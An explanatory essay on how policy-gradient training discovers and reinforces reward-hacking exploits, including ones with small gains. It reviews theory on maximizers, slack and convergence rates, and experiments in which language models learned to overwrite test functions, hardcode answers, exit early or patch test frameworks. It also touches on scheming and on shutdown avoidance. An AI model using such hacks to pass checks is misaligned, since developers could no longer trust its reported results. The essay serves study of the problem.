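# Whether gradient training finds and learns exploits that pay only slightly more

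## Choosing the best option and being trained by rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at following instructions, solving mathematics problems or writing code.

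Rewards seldom match exactly what the developer wants. For example, a developer who wants working programs may reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, but the model can pass them by hardcoding the expected answers. An exploit is a behavior like this, which earns reward by getting around a rule, test or safeguard instead of doing the task as intended. Some exploits earn far more reward than honest work. It is much less obvious what happens when an exploit earns only slightly more. Training does not consist of an agent choosing among options, so a small difference in reward may have little effect on it, even though an ideally rational agent would always take the better option.

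### The clean-maximizer argument

In standard decision theory, an ideal agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and beliefs about how likely each outcome is under each option. An option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent believes each outcome is under that option.

1. The agent ranks every option it can think of by expected utility.
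2. It takes the option at the top.
3. Suppose its designers have added a restriction, and one option is an exploit that gets around it. The effort the exploit takes, the chance that someone notices and any penalty that would follow are already part of its expected utility.
4. If the exploit still comes out on top, the agent takes it, whether it beats the honest option by 0.4 or by 0.0000001.

A perfect maximizer will prefer an exploit to compliance if it offers any net gain, however small. A restriction therefore holds against such an agent only if no way around it yields a net gain, which is hard to ensure in a complicated environment. This can fairly be called the "clean-maximizer argument", since it assumes that nothing interferes with the agent's choice of the best option.

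A modest goal does not get rid of the problem. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on agents that would stop at "good enough", gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI can never be quite certain that the car is pink, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, so it can always gain something by putting in more effort. A looser rule, which accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, permits a relaxed plan but also permits extreme ones, and an agent under that rule might find it acceptable to build a maximizer to do the job. One proposed remedy, the quantilizer, picks at random among (say) the top 1% of outcomes instead of aiming for the single best.

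In AI safety, the argument goes back to wiki entries that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer in the field, worked on in the mid-2010s. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what tends to happen when designers penalize an AI for a bad behavior. If the AI's criterion ranks X first and the penalty removes X, the new top option is often X′, the option most like X that escapes the penalty. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with the goal of making humans happy tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage until it can conceive of giving people heroin. The programmers attach a penalty of 100 units of utility to that. The AI turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list, then to building a machine to administer the heroin, then to paying humans to do it, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each patch works until the AI gets smarter and can consider new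 options.

Yudkowsky attached three conditions to this. The AI must choose actions by their consequences, or else run "some other search" that may find a similar X′ when X is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all of X's neighbors, unlike tic-tac-toe, where one can check every square. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, as a chess programmer can specify a win. Even a poor optimizer can have this problem. If some quirk makes an early chess program keep putting its queen on the right edge of the board and the programmers ban that move, the same quirk may make it put the queen on the left edge instead.

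Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed in the discussion below the entry, but he took the problem as a reason not to build an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He doubted that reasonable people would build one and then patch it. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents will be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected that such agents would, and said he would state in the entry that the problem comes from consequentialism or bounded maximizing.

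Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns the same worry into a design rule that the human operators and the AI should never come into conflict. If an AI ought to stay off the internet, its designers should first try to build one that would not try to get online, and cut the connection only as a fallback, like the containment shell around a nuclear reactor. Under this rule, a search for ways past a safeguard is already a failure. Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, calls it a bug even when the designers strongly expect the search to find nothing. He concedes that the rule is hard to follow, because the searches people want can lead to unwanted ones. A capable agent that looks for ways to fetch the coffee will, by default, also look for ways to avoid being shut down before it has fetched it. The entry calls preventing this a major open problem.

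None of this is a prediction about tiny gains in training. In the happiness story, the forbidden options presumably beat telling jokes by a wide margin. The claim about narrow margins follows only if the AI also ranks its options exactly and always takes the first. The entries also don't explain how training would produce such an AI. The phrase "some other search" matters most here, because training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights, moving toward higher reward. Training might satisfy Yudkowsky's first condition even if the model being trained does no planning. Whether it would find and keep an X′ worth one percent more depends on how the search works.

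### How a reward changes a model

Language model training uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, but "reward" is easy to mistake for another word for utility. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* poses the nearest unblocked strategy problem for an AI that maximizes a reward and has had a patch added to it.

A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The usual way to train one by reinforcement is the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out for language models. The training program takes a task and lets the policy produce one or more sampled attempts, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a reward. The program then works out the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward that the policy currently gets on that task, and changes the model's weights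 by

η × A × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here x is the task, y is the output the policy produced, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gave to that output. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. If the advantage A is positive, the weights move in that direction and y becomes more likely, and if A is negative, they move the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

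Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a coding task, and five pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.625, so each passing attempt has an estimated advantage of +0.375 and each failing one −0.625. A program with hardcoded answers gets the same +0.375 as an honest solution if it passes, and the same −0.625 if it fails. An exploit with a slightly higher pass rate can gain on honest solutions only by making up a slightly larger share of the passes than of the attempts.

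Lambert shows that subtracting the average does not change the direction in which the weights move on average over many samples. The subtraction reduces the random variation between individual updates, called sampling noise. The updates are still fairly noisy because each depends on a small set of rollouts, and they are noisier when rewards are sparse and many are just 0 or 1.

No step in the training cycle lists the possible behaviors, compares their expected rewards and selects the best. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) based his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* on this fact. He argues that reward under policy gradients strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than expressing how good outcomes are, and that a trained model will not necessarily optimize for reward.

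Textbook theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement learning algorithms end up at the best possible policy, and if those theorems covered real training, they would revive the clean-maximizer argument. Turner answers that real training does not meet their conditions. If it did, he remarks, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the far side of the world would force a learner to travel there and take it. Real learners do not try everything, since one that did would soon kill itself, and a reward that nobody has collected reinforces nothing. This seems right for exploits the policy never tries, but it has little force against an exploit that the policy occasionally produces.

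Turner's argument still allows for models to learn exploits. In a follow-up, he distinguishes seeking the reward signal for its own sake from finding unintended solutions, such as hardcoded test answers, and reports that frontier models often do the latter. He also withdrew one of his earlier arguments because language models already know what a reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning aimed at getting it. A model that reasons its way to exploits might do some of the comparing and choosing that the training algorithm does not.

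### One exploit, two kinds of process

Suppose that honest work on a coding task passes the tests 60% of the time and an exploit passes 61% of the time. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The exploit's gain, Δ, is the extra reward it earns on average, which here is 0.01. Before reinforcement begins, the policy produces the exploit in one in a thousand rollouts, so the exploit's starting probability, p0, is 0.001.

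A maximizer that is given these pass rates and optimizes only for passing uses the exploit on every attempt, including the first. The exploit's starting probability does not affect its choice.

The training algorithm compares each reward with the policy's average reward, which is 0.999 × 0.60 + 0.001 × 0.61 = 0.60001. The exploit's average advantage is 0.61 − 0.60001, or about +0.01. Honest work has an average advantage of 0.60 − 0.60001 = −0.00001, which is close to zero because the policy does honest work 99.9% of the time. Neither number is visible in a single rollout, where a pass has an advantage of about +0.4 and a failure about −0.6, whichever method the policy used.

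To see what these advantages do to the policy, it helps to strip the model down to a two-way choice. In a softmax policy each option has an adjustable score, called a logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Let p be the current probability of the exploit. With probability p the rollout is an exploit, its average advantage is (1 − p)Δ, and the update moves the exploit's logit by η(1 − p) times that. With probability 1 − p the rollout is honest, its average advantage is −pΔ, and the update moves the exploit's logit by −ηp times that, which is a small push upward, since the two minus signs cancel. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases add up to an average push per rollout of

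η × p × (1 − p) × Δ.

The gain enters as a multiplier, and so does the probability of the behavior.

| Gain Δ | Probability of exploit | Maximizer's choice | Average push on the exploit's logit, as a multiple of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | exploit | 0.00001 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | exploit | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | exploit | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | exploit | 0.00000001 |

The third column never changes, while the fourth runs over a range of 250,000 to one. (Some algorithms rescale the advantages before the update, which changes the size of the push.)

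The sign of the gain still matters because it sets the direction of the average update. In this simple model, any positive gain, however small, makes the exploit more likely on average. With exact averages and unlimited time, the policy would end up using the exploit almost always. The clean-maximizer argument is therefore defensible as a description of where training is heading, and the remaining dispute is about how far a real training run gets.

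*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It holds that training favors behavior that earns more reward but does not push all the way to the optimum, so a prediction has to weigh the strength of the selection against what the model was like beforehand. The essay's main evidence is that many current models likely finish reinforcement learning without various exploits that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them, and so stay closer to their pretrained behavior. This is a judgment, not a measurement, and it concerns exploits in general, including ones with large gains. The same reasoning should hold at least as strongly for small gains.

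### Slack

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Several of the arguments he weighs depend on very small differences between possible models, so in a section called *On "slack" in training* he asks how hard training pushes a model toward maximal reward. If it pushes hard, leaving little slack, the fact that a model would earn less than it could is a strong reason to expect that training will not produce it. If there is a lot of slack, the reason is weak. He compares the first case to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind, and the second to a firm whose employees drink martinis at lunch and only need to bring in some profit, some of the time. He admits that he cannot make the idea much more precise and that it may mislead.

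Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence on each input, and supposes that a scheming model uses ten of them to work out that it should play along with training. That is about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward. A scheming model might also get by with a simpler goal, but by his estimate this saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, a thousand times less. Training would remove the schemer only if it were sensitive to a difference of 0.1%, and Carlsmith is not convinced that it is. He thinks such differences could easily be "in the noise" compared with the size of the model's scratchpad or the point at which developers stop training. The same doubt applies to the coding exploit, where the difference is one percentage point of pass rate.

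Slack is separate from how varied the training tasks are. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects it encounters. A model that pursues anything gold then earns as much reward as one that pursues coins specifically, so no amount of pressure toward maximal reward separates the two. That pressure works only against models that earn less reward, such as one that sometimes pursues red objects instead.

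A model that passes up an exploit offering slightly more reward has slack, meaning that it gets less reward than it could. Carlsmith says that counting on slack for alignment smacks of wishful thinking. Slack widens the range of models that training might produce, but it gives no reason to expect that the model will miss maximal reward in the particular way its developers would like. He leans toward wanting less slack, because developers would then have a better idea of what they are getting. He also suspects that slack is adjustable, and that training longer and on more data would reduce it.

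His objection is strongest when nobody knows what the model was like before training. In the coding example, the policy is known to start out honest in 999 of 1,000 rollouts, and a weak push from training leaves it roughly where it was. Slack there protects a known starting point, which is better than a random draw from all the models that score nearly as well. Carlsmith's remark about longer training is a reason to trust this protection less. A developer who relies on a gain being too small to matter is relying on the length of the run, the amount of data and the settings of the algorithm, and people change all of these for reasons unrelated to exploits.

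### Three ways for a gain to be tiny

A gain of 0.01 is an average, and quite different situations can produce it.

The exploit may add a small bonus every time it is used. Suppose the reward is a graded score, honest work always scores 0.60, and padding the code with comments the grader favors always adds 0.01. Then every padded rollout scores 0.61, and comparing one with a single honest rollout is enough to reveal the difference.

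An exploit may instead give a slightly better chance of a large reward, as in the coding example, where it raises the pass rate from 60% to 61%. Each rollout earns either 1 or 0, and the exploit still fails 39% of the time, so the gain of 0.01 exists only as a difference between the two pass rates.

The gain may instead be large but available on few tasks. Suppose the exploit raises the pass rate from 60% to 100% on one task in forty, where the tests have a particular flaw, and makes no difference on the other thirty-nine. The average gain over all tasks is again 0.4 ÷ 40 = 0.01.

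An expected-utility maximizer that had to adopt one habit for all its tasks would value the three exploits equally, at +0.01 each. Policy-gradient training updates the model from individual rollouts on individual tasks, without computing that average. On the one flawed task in forty, Δ is 0.4, and the average push toward the exploit is forty times what it is in the coding example. On the other thirty-nine tasks there is no push, and how often the exploit appears depends on how far the model generalizes from the flawed one.

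## How an exploit comes to be sampled in the first place

Turner's point that an uncollected reward reinforces nothing holds for every exploit, however large the reward. Developers mostly train language models on-policy, with rollouts from the current policy rather than from human demonstrations or a stored archive. The policy therefore has to produce an exploit itself before the exploit's reward can affect training.

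The exploit's probability can still change before the model first samples it. The probabilities of all outputs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing a common output can make a similar, untried one more or less likely. But this change doesn't depend on the reward the untried output would get.

### The arithmetic of a first sighting

If the exploit's starting probability is p0, the chance that a single rollout lacks it is 1 − p0. The chance that N independent rollouts all lack it is (1 − p0)^N, so the chance of at least one sighting is

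1 − (1 − p0)^N.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p0)^N has to fall to 0.05. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p0) ≈ −p0 when p0 is small, N is about 3/p0. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used 256 rollouts per training step as the default in a large set of coding experiments, and the last column of this table uses the same number.

| Starting probability p0 | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a sighting | Training steps, at 256 rollouts each |
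|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | about 1 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | about 12 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | about 117 |
| 0.000001 | 3,000,000 | about 11,700 |

The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues contain more than 19.3 million rollouts, or about 59,000 per run. A run of that length would sample a one-in-a-thousand exploit about 59 times even if its probability never rose. The same run would have only a 6% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million exploit even once.

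The formula does not include the gain Δ, so an exploit that gains 0.01 is as likely to be sampled as one that gains 0.4, if both start with the same probability.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn by testing the model before training. If an exploit has a starting probability of 0.0005 and the developer inspects 1,000 samples, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it. A training run of 59,000 rollouts would sample it about 30 times. If a test of N samples doesn't turn up the exploit, p0 is probably below 3/N, but a training run usually draws far more samples than the test did.

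Exploits that take several steps can be extremely rare. Suppose an exploit requires the model to find the test file, read it, notice that it can write to the file, change the right function, keep the output in the expected format and avoid crashing the program. If the policy takes each of these six steps one time in ten, it completes the whole sequence one time in a million. Completing only five of the steps earns nothing extra, so training does not lead the policy toward the exploit gradually.

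This assumes that the steps are independent, and for a language model they may not be. A model trained on text that describes the trick may take the first step one time in ten and each later step nine times in ten, because it is now following a sequence it saw in training. The exploit then turns up in about one rollout in seventeen. Having a description of an exploit in the training data can therefore make it far more likely to be sampled than any plausible increase in the number of rollouts would.

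### Why one sighting is not enough

Take the earlier coding exploit and the two-way softmax policy again, with a learning rate of, say, 0.1. When the policy samples the exploit and it passes, the update raises its probability from 0.00100 to about 0.00108. The next sighting is still more than 900 rollouts away on average. And 39% of the time the exploit fails the tests, which lowers its probability to about 0.00089. A first sighting can easily leave the exploit rarer than before. (The next section takes up a proof that rare outputs barely affect training for a time.)

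Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed something like this in two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody told the models to use this access, but a large share of rollouts tried to rewrite the tests from the very first step. Most of these attempts earned little, because the models wrote new tests that their own solutions could not pass. Over roughly the first ten steps the attempts died away, and the models went back to trying to solve the problems. After about step 25 the rewriting returned in a form that worked, with print statements in place of the checks, and it dominated the rest of training. The pattern held across five random seeds for each model. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so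 runs with different seeds show how much depends on chance.)

The models often rewrote the tests from the start, but apparently they rarely did so in a way that earned reward. Learning depends on the p0 of the version that works. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models what a passing output looks like. A simpler possibility is that the print version had a low probability all along and needed a few thousand more rollouts to appear and become more common. Whether the models returned to the exploit also depended on how much reward they earned honestly. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems legitimately and never went back to the exploit, though Llama did.

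Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing and tools for training AI, measured the effect of starting frequency more directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward whenever a story contained a certain word. Each run used a different word.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Expected number in a batch of 128 | Steps until half the stories contained it |
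|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only slows an exploit down and that no level of rarity makes it safe. The first claim fits the table well, but the second goes beyond it, because even the rarest word turned up about once every five batches. If a word appeared in one in a million rollouts, a run of 12,800 rollouts would have about a 1% chance of containing it at all. The low frequencies are also uncertain, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/640 and the low figure for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story.

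In the coding experiments by Deng and colleagues, the starting rate was a much poorer guide. Most of their runs use a loophole like Wu and Tang's. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show it, and a model can replace the real tests by writing its own run_tests(). The training set has 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. A program gets a reward of 0.5 if it runs, and another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and recorded when hacking began, defined as the first step at which at least half the rollouts used or attempted the exploit.

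A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset much later than one that rarely did. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. For each of eight recipes, the researchers ran ten seeds with the larger model and repeatedly split them into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average. When the curriculum left the most hackable problems for last, the difference was 45%. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, it was exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset before training ended and all were scored at the final step.

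The two results are compatible. Prime Intellect started every run from the same model, and any story containing the word received the hidden reward. In the LeetCode runs, policies with different starting rates could also differ in how reliably the exploit worked and how far it spread across problems. Deng and colleagues also trained on a second loophole, in which the prompt showed a few example tests and passing those was enough. Among the rollouts that passed only the examples, flawed but genuine attempts were fairly common and hardcoded answers were much rarer, yet hardcoding took over.

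The researchers increased rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 and found that this could make onset earlier, which fits the sampling arithmetic. But they counted onset in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so an earlier onset does not show that the exploit needed fewer samples in total.

### Where the starting probability comes from

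A policy that started by producing random characters would almost never write a working test function, whether an honest one or an exploit. Language models start with what they learned from pretraining on human text and code, from fine-tuning on examples and sometimes from earlier reinforcement learning, and the prompt shifts their behavior further. Each of these can make an exploit more or less likely before the current run has rewarded anything.

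EleutherAI, a nonprofit that researches open language models, built a testbed called djinn to study how models come to use exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind of exploit has its own flawed checker, and there is also one secure checker. Some exploits require only a particular string in a comment, while others are hard even for the best open coding models. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw.

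The group expected reinforcement learning to bring out the exploits but had great trouble getting it to. It mainly trained the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and varied the feedback, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the "hacks" were honest but buggy attempts that passed a lax checker.

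EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 worked examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it did not ask, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. The starting probability of an exploit depends on both the model's ability to find it and its tendency to do so unprompted, and a test that asks the model to hack measures only the ability. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low unprompted rate explains why it learned so slowly in reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the comparison with GPT-OSS comes from fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning runs on both models.

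EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, a follow-up, tried to measure very low rates. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploits and saved copies during training to see when the model began using other kinds. After a single training step, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits. One kind that appeared at that stage included a string that made the checker skip its tests. Four kinds, generally more complicated, did not appear until much later. One of them required the program to inspect the code that had called it and read the expected answers from there. This order is what we would expect from the arithmetic of multi-step exploits, though EleutherAI notes that the pattern is not clear-cut.

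The early exploits also looked accidental. The researchers searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, 62.5% came with no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at a later one. The researchers also tried to estimate the exploit rate indirectly. They fed the model the openings of exploit-minded reasoning, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to have written those openings itself. At the first checkpoint the estimate was about 100,000 times too low, because it missed the main source of exploits, which was ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. A developer who looks only for deliberate cheating could badly underestimate p0.

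#### Demonstrations in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how little it can take to plant an exploit. In its task, an arithmetic game, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and can edit both, so it can pass by changing the target or by making the test always return True. The researchers count a rollout as a hack if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong, which they can check exactly.

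When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, which is a common way to clean such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and those solutions passed too, so about 1.2% of the dataset, or some 187 examples, were hacks.

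After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most of them had begun to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B never adopted the exploit. When the researchers repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B without the cheating examples, hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

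This is the clearest evidence that discovery can be the bottleneck. Both cases had the same loophole, reward and reinforcement learning, but differed in a small set of examples whose effect was barely visible before reinforcement learning began. The examples also determined which exploit the model used, so p0 is specific to each exploit rather than to "hacking" in general. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without the examples, changed the target.

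In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three small models started hacking later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every level, while the other two models leveled off at a lower rate when only 5% of the examples were hacks.

#### Documents and earlier training

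Descriptions of an exploit can also raise its starting probability, even without a demonstration. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic examined whether models that learn to hack in its production coding environments also become misaligned in unrelated situations. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced the study with open models in March 2026. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that Anthropic taught the model about the hacks either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them.

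The institute's tests suggest why the knowledge was needed. Its environments allowed three hacks: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and altering the testing software so that it reports a pass. Without a description, the original models never used any of them. The researchers then trained models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks. The trained models mentioned the hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the originals. In coding tasks with no hints, they used the hacks very rarely, so the documents had raised p0 from undetectable to very small.

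For two models that was enough. Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B, from a family whose developers publish the full training process, learned to hack during reinforcement learning in both of their runs. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not. When the researchers also described the hacks in the prompt, all four learned them, although that prompt told the models not to use them. Even the Olmo runs needed help, since the researchers had to use more rollouts per problem and let each update raise an output's probability further than before. (Such deliberate exploration is a subject of its own.)

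The GPT-OSS result differs from the one in djinn, where the model hacked readily after EleutherAI had trained it on worked exploits. The institute instead trained it on texts about exploits, and a model can learn that an exploit exists and still almost never try it. The comparison between the Olmo and GPT-OSS models is also uneven, because Golechha and colleagues started the Olmo models from checkpoints before any training as assistants, while the GPT-OSS models were finished products that OpenAI had trained in ways it does not fully disclose.

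Exploits can also come from earlier reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling that had additional reinforcement learning, on tasks where the models use tools. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9%, and treats the difference as suggestive evidence from a single model family. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar effect across tasks when they took models trained on the arithmetic game and gave them ordinary programming problems with some tests visible. Before training on the game, 4% of the solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests were hacks, and afterward 41% were. The models had learned to rewrite tests in the game, but on the programming problems they hardcoded answers. A new training run can therefore start with an exploit already fairly common because an earlier run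 rewarded a different one.

### Planted loopholes and small models

Discovery seems to be a bottleneck for exploits that a model would not otherwise think of. It is not the only one, since Llama 3.1 8B and the GPT-OSS models did not take up the hacks even after seeing demonstrations or descriptions of them. It is much harder to tell from these experiments how often a failure to discover an exploit would keep a model from learning it in a real training run.

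Exploits get sampled in these experiments partly because the researchers wanted hacking to happen. The LeetCode prompt names the function to overwrite, and djinn's problems contain hints. Golechha and colleagues moved to harder problems and filtered them until Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, which helped them get hacking more consistently. EleutherAI could not get much hacking from Qwen, so it decided to concentrate on GPT-OSS. These choices are sensible for studying what happens once a model hacks, but they make the frequency with which hacking takes over in published runs a poor estimate of its frequency in ordinary training.

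Planting only one or a few loopholes creates a bias in the other direction, because a large collection of realistic tasks may contain many that nobody has noticed. If there were a thousand different exploits, each with a starting probability of one in a million, the policy would produce some exploit about once in a thousand rollouts. Any particular exploit would be unlikely to turn up early, but a run of 59,000 rollouts would contain about 59 instances of exploitation. Training would still have to reinforce each exploit separately, unless the model generalized from one to another, as the models in Countdown-Code apparently did.

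Model size also matters, and it could make a model either more or less likely to learn an exploit. Most of the models in these experiments have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest has about 120 billion. A more capable model probably knows more exploits and can carry out longer ones without a mistake, and it may work one out by reasoning within a single task. But it also solves more problems honestly, so an exploit adds less to its reward.

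The gains in these experiments were mostly large, because the exploit earned full marks on problems the models often failed. Even in Countdown-Code, where the model with clean data reached 78% honestly, a hack that always passed would have gained another 22 percentage points. The evidence about how exploits first appear should still apply to gains of one point, because the size of the gain doesn't affect when a model first samples an exploit, but exploits with such small gains should not be expected to take over as quickly. Many exploits with tiny gains are also common from the start. For example, if a grader gives slightly higher scores to programs with unnecessary comments, and a model already adds them to a fifth of its programs, training can reinforce the habit immediately.

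## How fast a small gain grows without noise

Once a policy has begun to produce an exploit, how fast training makes it common depends mainly on how much extra reward the exploit gets and how often the policy already uses it. To isolate these two effects, this section assumes that every update follows the exact gradient, averaged over all the outputs the policy might produce and all the rewards it might get. Real updates are random, and the next section accounts for that randomness.

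### The two-option case

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update for a softmax policy in which each option a has its own logit θ(a):

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × π(a) × (r(a) − V).

Here r(a) is the option's average reward and V is the policy's current average reward, so the last factor is the advantage. In the two-way choice between the exploit, with probability p, and honest work, this gives the same push as before: each update raises the exploit's logit by ηΔp(1 − p). It also lowers the logit of honest work by that amount, so the gap between them grows by

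2ηΔp(1 − p).

A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If t counts updates, then

dp/dt = 2ηΔp²(1 − p)².

Integrating from p0 to one half gives the number of updates until the policy uses the exploit half the time:

T = [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] ÷ (2ηΔ).

When the exploit is rare, the term 1/p0 is much larger than the others, so T is about 1/(2ηΔp0). For the coding exploit, with Δ = 0.01, p0 = 0.001 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the full formula gives about 506,000 updates.

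The exploit rate barely changes for most of that time. The policy needs about 251,000 updates, half the total, to go from using the exploit in 0.1% of rollouts to 0.2%. The climb from 10% to 50% takes only 6,600. A developer watching the exploit rate would see an almost flat line and then a sudden jump, even though the training process had not changed. Growth slows again near 100%, and going from 50% to 99.9% takes another 506,000 updates.

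The probability appears squared because a rare exploit makes up a small part of the average update, and a given change in its logit moves its probability only slightly.

The ratios between these counts are more informative than the counts themselves, which don't translate into training steps for a language model. The counts depend on the learning rate and on each option having its own logit, whereas one step on a real model changes millions of shared weights.

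### Rarity and the training rule

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's output probabilities, not by how much it changes the parameters. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor π(a), so each logit moves by η times the option's advantage, however rare the option is. The gap between the logits grows by ηΔ per update, and the better option's probability rises from p0 to one half in ln((1 − p0)/p0) ÷ (ηΔ) updates.

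| Gain Δ | Starting probability p0 | Updates to one half, ordinary policy gradient | Updates to one half, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 506,000 | 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 54,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 51,000 | 690 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 500 million | 13,800 |

Under the ordinary gradient, making an exploit ten times as common at the start saves almost as many updates as making its gain ten times as large. Under the natural gradient, an exploit that is a thousand times rarer takes only twice as long to learn. The long delay for rare exploits therefore comes partly from the training rule, and a developer who changes the rule may lose that delay.

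With either rule, the policy eventually settles on the exploit if its gain is positive, however small. Mei and colleagues prove this for the ordinary gradient with any number of options. After t updates, the policy's average reward falls short of the best option's by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the policy also converges to the best option when the updates come from random samples, at any constant learning rate. The bound from Mei and colleagues is too loose to estimate how long training takes, though. At their learning rate of 0.4, it guarantees only that the coding exploit reaches a probability of one half within 200 million updates, while the two-option formula gives about 127,000.

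### Rare outputs among many

A language model has far more than two possible outputs, and they share weights. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a policy closer to this. Each output y has a fixed list of numbers, its features φ(y), and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights. The logit of y then changes at the rate

π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

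where the sum runs over all other outputs z. The first term is again probability times advantage. The second is the push that y receives from outputs with similar features, which matters most when an exploit works on many tasks. If no outputs share features, the second term is zero and the equation matches the one for separate logits.

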